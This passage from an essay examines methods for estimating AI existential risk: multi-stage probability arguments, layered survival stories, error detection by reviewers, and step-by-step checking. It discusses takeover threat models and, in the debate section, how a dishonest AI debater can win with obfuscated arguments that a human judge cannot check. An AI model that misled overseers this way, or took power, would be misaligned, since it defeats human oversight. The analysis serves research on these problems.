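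He gives them anyway because the alternative is a phrase such as "significant risk", which one reader may take to mean 1% and another 40%. This seems right, because such a phrase would hide the disagreement about the fifth premise that 40% and 5% make obvious. But readers may remember the final number and forget the warning. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the 1975 study of splitting reported 66.5 billion cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station, when the correct number was 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the wrong figure, and apparently nobody questioned it.

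People make their ranges too narrow, which limits the benefit of giving ranges instead of single numbers. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

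Giving a range of probabilities does not fix unclear definitions. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness", part of Carlsmith's first premise, could mean two things. The superforecasters as a group also gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half their figure for the first premise. The definitions differ, so both numbers could be right, but Carlsmith questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap. He encourages others to write more exact versions of his premises, although very exact ones may leave out some of the scenarios that worry people.

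## Whether multiplying many stages biases the answer

The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's six premises put the probability that all six are true at about five times the product of their separate figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky would expect a gap in that direction, because he argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who list stages, give each a probability and multiply will often get an answer that is far too low.

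He describes three faults. People judge a later stage as it looks today, instead of assuming that the earlier stages have already happened. They avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every extra stage lowers the product, whatever the event. And they treat a stage as necessary when there is another way to reach the outcome. He adds that a critic who wants a low number has a motive to list more stages.

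### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 article on Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, lists Silver's six stages: free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which he rounded to 2%.

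By late March 2016, Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would survive the remaining two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75%. That requires probabilities of about 90% for one stage and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky points out that such figures would have sounded overconfident in advance.

Avoiding high probabilities at each stage can make the final answer much too low. Suppose the right probability for each of six stages is 97%, but a cautious forecaster won't go above 80%. The right answer is 0.97^6, or 83%, but the forecaster gets 0.8^6, or 26%, even though none of the six figures looks outrageous.

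It is less clear that multiplication misled Silver. Gizmodo reports that on a podcast that August he gave Trump a 2% chance, while one guest said 0% and a colleague joked that it was minus 10%. The others were just as dismissive without multiplying any stages. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* blames a theory that party insiders choose the nominee, which made it hard for analysts to accept what the polls showed. Someone who believes that theory will give Trump a low chance whether they split the estimate into six stages or use only one.

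The market price in March is also an imperfect test of Silver's 25%. Traders knew how well Trump had done in the first four stages, while Silver's figure had to cover every way he could have survived them, including narrowly.

### How far later stages should rise

Suppose a reader finds two views of the world equally likely. On the gloomy view, institutions are weak, and each of four stages on the way to a disaster has a 90% chance. On the cheerful view, each has a 30% chance. The first stage therefore has a 60% chance. If it happens, the gloomy view becomes more likely, which raises the chance of the second stage to 75%. By the same reasoning, the third has an 84% chance and the fourth 88%. The product is 33%. A reader who leaves out these updates and gives all four stages 60% gets 13%.

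One analyst checked the estimates by Carlsmith's reviewers for a shared outlook of this kind. Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. For example, those who expected safe systems to be much harder to build also tended to think that AI systems would go on to take power. The analyst rightly put almost no trust in this result. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and the analyst left one out. Nate Soares gave figures for a three-premise version of the argument, which the analyst spread over the longer list. The correlations also come from the same few people, so they aren't independent of each other.

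A strong correlation would suggest that a general outlook influences all six figures. It wouldn't show that any reviewer had made a mistake, because each may already have allowed for that influence.

### Two replies

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his figures were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that reached that stage would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He knew of no other route worth counting, since he put the chance of physical revival below 0.1%. He had also wanted cryonics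 to work, and had decided beforehand how high the probability must be for him to sign up.

Kaufman conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone made failure 75% likely. He also conceded that it is very hard to reason as if one had really seen the earlier stages happen. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example of this difficulty. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make it more likely that someone develops the technology for revival.

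Kaufman thinks multiplying stages is a good method in general. Businesses use it to predict what share of a website's visitors will buy something, and he says this works much better than guessing the share directly. But he gives no figures, and a business can measure each step, which nobody can do for premises about future AI.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more basic reply, joking about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The chain rule is a theorem, so if the product is wrong, either someone treated an optional stage as required or at least one of the numbers is wrong. Another reader complained that the name "multiple stage fallacy" invites equivocation, because it could mean using stages at all or making particular mistakes with them.

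I think these replies are right that calling an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't refute it until the critic says which figure is wrong and why.

A direct estimate is not a neutral standard either. Bar-Hillel found that people who judge by feel tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen.

### Which side needs many things to go right

*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by Soares, applies Yudkowsky's criticism to AI. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, they give each one about 50%, and an argument with n steps comes out near 1 in 2^n. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares suspects that it reflects the format more than the evidence.

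Soares tried both versions himself and got 77% from the three-premise version and 69% from the six-premise version. Using more stages lowered his answer by 8 points, but he and Carlsmith were about 70 points apart, so most of their disagreement must have another source. In the three-premise version, they differed most on whether misaligned systems, once in use, would cause an existential catastrophe. Soares gave that 95% and Carlsmith 20%.

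Soares's stronger point is that the answer depends on which outcome is given the long list of requirements. Carlsmith had also written a version of his argument with premises about things going well, but in that version humanity survives if any one of them holds. Giving each of six such premises a 50% chance therefore puts the chance of survival at 63 in 64. Soares suggests instead listing what survival requires: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes safety seriously. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

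Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. If it had a 30% chance of doing so, its overall chance of survival would be 46%, twice the product. He also thinks that some claims really do require many things to happen, and nobody should refuse to multiply for a claim like "You will win the lottery, and then lightning will strike you while a shark eats you." When the stages share a common cause, he would make that cause a separate premise. In the Trump example, it might be that Trump is a very effective campaigner.

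The forecaster Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, compares the problem to a board game, in which players plan for positions that would probably win. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular AI system will take power. Lifland thinks they should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody releases such a system. If each of 20 developers independently has a 97% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are is only 54%. Lifland's own figures for the six premises multiply to 30%. Carlsmith agreed that the number of developers matters, but thought a broad focus on winning would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing safe AI.

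Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives a much longer list of things that must go right, and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He anticipates the objection that he is committing Yudkowsky's fallacy in reverse. He accepts that the items are correlated, because a world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the rest. However many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence. His confidence therefore depends mainly on that judgement, for which he cites the American government's response to COVID. A commenter also noticed that the argument relies on a premise the list never states, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

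### Layers that must all fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but they need only one thing to go right. They describe four layers of protection:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

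Destruction requires all four layers to fail, so its probability is the product of four conditional probabilities of failure. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk over the next few thousand years is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. At 90% per layer it is 0.01%, and at 10% it is 66%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that at least one of the first two layers will hold must be more than 75% sure that at least one of the last two will hold if the first two fail, to put the risk below 5%.

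Their arithmetic contains two slips. They say that chances of 5% to 25% per layer give a risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75^4). They also say that their optimist rates survival 6,561 times as likely as their pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between the two risks of destruction. The chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three. Neither slip affects the main conclusion.

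Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that 50% is too generous for the last layer. The best way to control powerful AI may be to use other AI, which won't work if AI systems have the wrong goals. If half of the possible methods of control depend on the third layer in this way, the last layer has only a 25% chance once the third has failed. The risk rises to 9.4%. Counting methods that depend on a ban as well raises it to 10.4%. (Grossi calls the first change an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.)

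This criticism doesn't invalidate the formula, which already uses the probability that the last layer works when the others have failed. Grossi shows how easily someone can fill in 50% without thinking about that condition. His own figures depend just as much on how he divides up the methods. If only a quarter of the methods relied on well-behaved AI, the risk would be 7.8%.

Grossi also doubts that anyone can account for survival stories that nobody has thought of. A fifth layer with a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. An optimist can lower the risk by listing more layers, just as Silver could lower Trump's chances by listing more stages.

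The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that a list of ways humanity could survive is likely to leave some out, so it gives an upper bound on the risk. A list of ways humanity could be destroyed gives a lower bound for the same reason. He recommends making both estimates, because a lower bound above the upper bound would prove that at least one of them is wrong. Both bounds hold only if the probabilities assigned to the items on each list are right.

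Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you list the obvious reasons for staying away, it would be odd for the friend to stay away for some other reason. People have a lot of experience with parties, but even mechanics, who have a lot of experience with cars, gave far too little weight to the causes missing from a fault tree.

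### The same error in lists of routes

Arguments that something can happen in many ways have the opposite bias. If there are six independent routes to an outcome, each with a true chance of 3%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 17%. A reader who finds 3% too dismissive and gives each route 20% instead gets 74%.

Each fault Yudkowsky describes has a counterpart here. People may estimate how likely a later route is without assuming that the earlier ones failed, although those failures would be evidence that the outcome is hard to reach. They may avoid assigning probabilities close to zero. They may also count a route as sufficient when it depends on a further step whose failure would block every route.

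*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains an argument of this form. It holds that AI able to do science could quickly outperform humans because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. That may be true, but it is a separate claim for each advantage, and the same problem could undermine several of them. If great speed turned out not to be enough because experiments take time, mathematical ability might not be enough for the same reason. Authors who say that many routes lead to a conclusion often give no numbers, which makes this error harder to spot than a long multiplication.

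### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a good test of the dispute. "Transformative" here means that AI can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, which the paper sets at $25 an hour. The paper multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered it in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%.

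| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
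| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities to get 0.4%, and they admit that doing this is "almost fated to produce low odds". They respond to two of Yudkowsky's charges. They say their steps are general enough to cover all the realistic routes. They also say they imagined a world on course for transformative AI, where chip factories are built far faster than today but the risks of war and regulation are also higher.

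The second defence is only partly convincing. Their 5% for depressions assumes about 20 years in which one could strike. If the technology arrived after ten years, there would be half as much time for a depression, a war or a pandemic to stop it. They also say that making enough chips will be easy if AI needs little computation and nearly impossible if it needs a great deal. Low running costs, the third step, make it more likely that AI needs little computation, so anyone who assumes that step succeeded should consider the fifth, chip production, more likely to succeed too.

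The authors answer the charge about middling numbers only indirectly, by inviting readers to put in their own figures and predicting that few will get above 10%. Yudkowsky complains that people will get a low result for almost any event if the list of stages is long enough. The authors also say that their result is much lower than their own intuition. They trusted the multiplied result, but the gap could equally have been a reason to recheck the steps.

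As of late 2026, some of their evidence is out of date. They argued that AI still struggled with walking and driving, and listed 31 forecasts of self-driving cars, of which 27 had already proved too optimistic. Eight of the 31 came from the head of Tesla. Waymo, which they described as short of human-level performance after 14 years, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Robots that learned to walk in simulation now walk outdoors. Their scepticism about radiology has held up better, since hospitals still employ radiologists.

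No step is complete by the paper's own standard, and nobody can settle the last five before 2043 unless transformative AI arrives sooner. But the first two look much more likely than they did when the paper was written. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Raising the first step to 90% and the second to 70% would be enough to take the product past 1%. The paper's estimate for the third step also looks doubtful. It assumes that AI would need roughly as much computation as a human brain, which the paper puts at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, give or take a factor of 10,000. Language models already do a lot of skilled office work with far less than 10^20.

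Even if the first three steps were certain, the probabilities of the other seven would still multiply to about 10%. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2043 therefore has to dispute the figures for robots, chips and derailment as well, or show that those steps are correlated or unnecessary.

The paper is also a poor argument for low *risk*. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. They point out that a superintelligent system able to destroy humanity in one attack wouldn't have to be cheap, so it could arrive without the third step.

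### Checks a reader can run

The simplest check is to write down a direct estimate before looking at the stages, then compare it with the product. If the two differ by a factor of five, the reader can go through the stages to find out why, whereas averaging the two would hide the problem.

Readers can test whether they are giving stages middling probabilities out of habit by splitting one stage in two. A stage with an 80% chance might become two stages of about 89% each. A reader inclined to give each half 80% would lower the combined probability to 64% without learning anything. Joining two stages and estimating them as one tests for the same habit.

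Conditioning on earlier stages is easier with a concrete picture of them. Before judging the fourth stage, a reader can write a short news report from a world in which the first three have happened, including why they happened and who turned out to be wrong. If that explanation would also make the fourth stage likely, the reader should assign it a higher probability.

A slower check is to rebuild the argument the other way round. A reader who has listed the steps needed for catastrophe can list about as many steps needed for survival, then ask what happens if any given step on either list fails. Suppose the first list gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and the second a 22.5% chance of survival. These can't both be right, because the two chances should add up to 100%. Much of the gap may disappear once the reader counts the catastrophes that skip a step on the first list and the ways of surviving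 without every step on the second.

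## How many errors readers and language models find

These checks only work if the reader notices the errors, and readers miss many of them. The best measurements come from medical journals, where researchers planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the peer reviewers reported.

### Planted errors in medical papers

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fake report of a migraine drug trial, with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. About 200 replied. Those who recommended rejecting the paper found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who recommended accepting it found 17%. Overall, 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the results plainly failed to support the conclusions, which is the kind of fault that matters most in a long argument.

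Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number they found. One group didn't know it was taking part in a study and did no better than the others, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low scores.

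Training helps reviewers find slightly more errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recruited about 600 reviewers from the medical journal BMJ and sent them three papers, each with nine planted major errors. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received materials to study at home, and a control group got nothing. On the second paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 of the nine errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. On the third, about six months after the training, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

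Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to 2022, found only one trial that measured the effect of training on error detection. Reviewers in that trial found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. These averages match those in the third BMJ paper, so this is probably the same trial and not independent confirmation.

The averages don't show the large differences between people and between errors. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of the reviewers in a trial with nine planted errors found one or none. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers most often found a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed this error, compared with less than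 40% of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper, in which case their counts understate their ability. But this can't explain why reviewers who recommended acceptance missed errors, and in both Baxt's trial and the BMJ trial the more lenient reviewers found fewer.

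If each reviewer independently has a one-in-three chance of noticing any given error, three reviewers would find about 70% of the errors between them, and five would find about 87%. In practice, adding reviewers helps less than this, because they tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones.

Reviewers of medical trials also have an advantage over readers of AI risk arguments, because trials have standard methods and well-known ways to go wrong. A reviewer can use a checklist to ask how the researchers assigned patients and how many patients dropped out. Nobody has an equally good checklist for an argument about what goals future AI systems will have.

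### Mathematicians and short proofs

Experts do much better when a text is short and an error is clear. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, asked 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students to judge six short proofs, three of which had clear mistakes. One flawed proof relied on the claim that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. This fails for 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 but whose prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected all three flawed proofs. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments, about the rate expected from guessing.

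The mathematicians split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6 on the other three proofs. One of these was meant to show that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then *n* is too. It went from *n* × *n* = 3*x* directly to the conclusion that 3 divides *n*. The conclusion is true, but only because 3 is prime, which is an unstated premise. The same step fails for 4, since 36 = 6 × 6 is divisible by 4 but 6 isn't. Five mathematicians accepted the proof and seven rejected it.

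In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave the same proof to eight other mathematicians. All of them saw the gap and knew the theorem that would fill it. Five rejected the proof, each with some reservation. Weber thinks they struggled because they didn't know which theorems the student was allowed to assume.

Participants in one study thought aloud as they read, so the researcher could see how they checked each line. Of the 225 claims they could have questioned, they accepted 122 at once without comment, accepted 77 after some thought, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about six. In 19 of the 77 cases, they relied on examples instead of a general reason, and twice on a single example. One participant checked a claim about all even numbers by trying the number 2.

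Even experts, then, examine only the steps that feel doubtful to them. This saves time, but the experiments on confidence suggest that it is a poor way to find an error that most readers share.

Inglis and Alcock also tracked their participants' eyes. The mathematicians and the students took about the same time, but the students spent more of it on formulas (55% against 45%). The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which suggests they were working out what justified each step. Readers of an essay can do this deliberately by stopping at each "therefore" and asking what would have to be true for the conclusion to follow.

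A larger study also found substantial disagreement over a less clear-cut proof. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians about one short calculus proof. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most people who had accepted it didn't change their minds when shown an objection raised by other mathematicians.

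Agreement is much stronger on ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus on the typical ones, but not on a visual argument or one that used a computer.

Long informal arguments contain far more unstated steps than any of these proofs. Two careful readers of Carlsmith's report could therefore notice the same gap and still disagree about whether it is an error. How many errors a reader counts depends partly on how much they expect an author to spell out.

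### Estimating how many errors remain

Two reviewers who work separately can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many errors both missed. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way ecologists estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch another batch and see how many are marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 8 errors in an argument, another finds 6, and 3 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 3 of the second reviewer's 6 errors, or half of them. If that reviewer found half of *all* the errors, and the total found was 8, there must be 16. In general,

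estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

The two lists contain 8 + 6 − 3 = 11 different errors. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* estimates how many errors remain by multiplying the number that only A found by the number that only B found, then dividing by the number that both found. Here, the estimate is 5 × 3 / 3 = 5.

The mathematician George Pólya suggested this method for proofreaders in the 1970s. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) uses a mathematical model of proofreaders to justify it.

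With so few errors, the estimate is very rough. If the reviewers had found 2 errors in common instead of 3, the estimated total would be 24, and with 4 in common it would be 12. With none in common, the formula would require dividing by zero. A common correction is to add one to each of the three counts and subtract one from the result, which gives about 15 here and works even with no overlap.

More seriously, the method usually underestimates the number of errors. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, written for a project that proofreads old books, explains that the formula assumes every error is equally easy to find. Suppose two reviewers check an argument that contains 20 errors. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing each of the ten obvious errors and a 10% chance of noticing each of the ten subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds nine errors, and 6.5 of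 these are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 12.5. Together the reviewers have found 11.5, so they conclude that about one error remains, when the average is 8.5.

The reviewers agree so closely because they both find the obvious errors, and the formula counts this agreement as a sign that they are thorough. If they share an assumption that makes a bad step look fine, neither will list the error, and it won't affect the overlap. Two people who both assume that a capable system must have lasting aims could agree on every other fault in an argument, and the formula would then estimate that no errors remain.

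Software companies have tried capture-recapture on programs and design documents. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that the method underestimates the remaining faults because real inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested several versions of the method on data from real software projects and also found underestimates, which were largest with fewer than four inspectors.

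The method can also give too high a number. If one reviewer checks only the facts and the other only the logic, they will find few of the same errors even if both are thorough. Both reviewers should therefore look for every kind of error. They should also come from different sides of the dispute, so that they are less likely to miss the same errors. They should treat the result as closer to a minimum than a best guess. They will also have to decide when two differently worded complaints are about the same error, which is easy for a misprint and hard for a hidden premise.

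### Checking one step at a time

Reviewers who read a whole text can be swayed by the story or by a conclusion they like. One remedy is to give each step to a reviewer who sees only that step. In 2020, Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break difficult thinking into smaller parts, published an experiment on this approach, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure either that the claim was true or that it was false. Either way, the expert then built the best argument for the claim, a "claim tree" with a few subclaims under the main claim and short quotes from the review under each subclaim. Another expert added quotes that counted against each step.

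Some judges saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. None of them saw the review. The final analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The trees had 207 steps, about four each, and each step got an average of 7.5 judgements.

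Ought combined the judgements with a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its tree passes. Applying the rule requires choosing which judgement to use when judges disagree about a step, such as the middle one or one of the lowest, and how high that judgement must be for the step to pass.

The best settings for these trees used almost the lowest judgement for each step and required it to be above 23%, so one very sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. With these settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims (a recall of 42%) and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 91% of the claims it accepted were true (its precision).

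Those figures are less impressive than they sound because Ought chose the settings after seeing the results. It also chose the best settings for two simpler tests, in which judges saw either the claim alone or just the claim and quotes for and against it.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% |
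| Claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% |
| One step of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% |

Ought confirmed that judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, yet with the right settings they reached a precision of 100%. High precision at settings chosen afterwards is therefore weak evidence that a method works. Trees with subclaims did only slightly better than a claim with a few quotes, and the results don't show whether the difference is real. The precision of the trees fell to about 60% with more ordinary settings, which required the 25th percentile of the judgements to be above 50%.

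The results were so sensitive because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average judgement was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. But they gave higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones, and trees for false claims were more likely to contain a step that looked very weak. The step-by-step method found some of the bad arguments, but not reliably.

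With the more ordinary settings, the method had accepted nine false claims. Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them and that individual steps were too complex in eight (most had both problems). In one tree, the claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics was what the reviewer was glad about. It was in fact the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point out this gap, because rebuttals had to be quotes and a quote can't show that evidence is missing.

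A missing piece of evidence here is much like a hidden premise. People who saw the shortened fault trees likewise gave too little weight to the missing branches. Ought suggests letting critics write objections in their own words. This seems sensible, but Ought hadn't tested it.

The method also rejected 12 true claims. In eight of these cases, mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to the rejection. In others, the evidence was spread through the review. A critic might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film experimental without ever calling it that, and no short quote would convey this. The method could fail in a similar way on a long essay whose case depends on many small observations that support each other.

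The longer a sound argument is, the more likely the weakest-link rule is to reject it. If each sound step has a 95% chance of passing, a sound argument with four steps has an 81% chance of passing, but one with fifty steps has only an 8% chance. More lenient settings would let more bad steps through. For a long argument, it is probably better to use the judgements to choose which steps to check more closely than to accept or reject the whole argument.

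Ought calls the experiment exploratory. Its staff wrote the claims and the trees, and chose claims that suited this format. Its judges had an easier task than someone checking an argument about AI, because an expert could settle each claim by reading one page.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Step-by-step checking assumes that someone can spot a bad step by looking at it. Research on AI debate has shown how this can fail. In these debates, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that a false answer will need a false step somewhere, and that the honest system will point to it.

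In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how the dishonest side in a debate can win by making a long argument. The honest side knows the argument must contain a mistake but can't find it, and the dishonest side may not know where it is either.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. If someone claims that such a number *is* prime, they can divide the claim into a million smaller claims, each that the number has no factor within a certain range. At least one of these must be false, because the number does have factors. But finding out which could take longer than the age of the universe, so a critic would not be able to name the false one when a judge asks.

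The judge can't let the critic win just by asserting that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Readers of long arguments about AI have the same problem. Someone who finds a conclusion absurd may be right to suspect an error they can't locate, but the same suspicion would also lead them to reject a sound argument.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose different rules. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability, not find the flaw. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and defends the challenge by breaking that claim down in turn. This continues until the pieces are simple enough for a person to judge.

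Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The prover could pick a step at random and claim that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100, the estimate would be one percentage point too low, and in the remaining case it would be 99 points too high. If the prover wins or loses in proportion to these gaps, it gains nothing on average. A prover with a sound argument, however, can defend every step and force the estimates up.

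The main result is a proof that, under certain assumptions, the honest side can win without far more computing power than its opponent. The most important assumption is stability, which roughly means that a true claim must have a supporting argument whose conclusion stays about as probable when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. A chain of 100 necessary steps doesn't meet this condition, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers that of the conclusion to 37%. An argument with spare premises is much more likely to meet it.

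Short arguments can also be stable. Subtracting one percentage point from each of Carlsmith's six original figures lowers his result only from 5.1% to 4.6%. But he and the superforecasters differed by 35 points on the fifth premise, and the proposal offers little help with that disagreement. It needs a human judge who can settle the simplest claims at the end of the debate. If those claims are about how institutions will respond to an unprecedented disaster, breaking them down further may never produce claims a judge can check.

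A reader who suspects that a long argument is wrong but can't find the error can write down a probability for each step and ask the author to defend the steps whose probabilities seem too low. This is fairer than rejecting the argument without explanation.

### Language models as critics

Language models can read a long argument in seconds without tiring. The useful measurements of a critic are its detection rate (the share of real errors it reports) and how many of its reports are false alarms.

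Guijin Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the problems it reported were on the list of known errors. Some of the rest may have been real errors that nobody had reported, so at most 94% of its reports were false alarms.

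Models did better later that year on planted errors. For a test called *FLAWS*, Sarina Xi and colleagues (2025) used language models to create 713 cases, each a peer-reviewed paper with an inserted error that undermined a key claim. When each model could name up to ten suspicious passages, the best one, GPT-5, included the planted error 39% of the time. A reader would still have to check as many as ten passages to find one error.

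False alarms were much rarer when people judged each report on its merits. Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. That figure doesn't show how many mistakes the model missed.

The 21% and 39% aren't directly comparable with the results for the BMJ reviewers, who found about a third of the planted errors, because the errors and papers were different and the reviewers weren't asked for ten guesses. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the 21% and 39% probably underestimate what the best ones can find now.

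The share of warnings that are false alarms depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, of which 5 are bad, and a model flags 80% of the bad steps and 10% of the good ones. The model will flag 4 bad steps and 9 or 10 good ones, so only about 30% of its warnings will be right. Checking only the flagged steps is still far less work than checking all 100, but a reader who believes every warning will reject a lot of sound reasoning and find fault with nearly every long argument.

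Son and colleagues ran the models eight times and found that they rarely reported the same errors again. Running a model repeatedly may therefore find more errors, but the overlap between runs can't be used to estimate the total number of errors by capture-recapture. That method assumes that every reported error is real. False alarms that differ from run to run reduce the overlap and make the estimate far too high.

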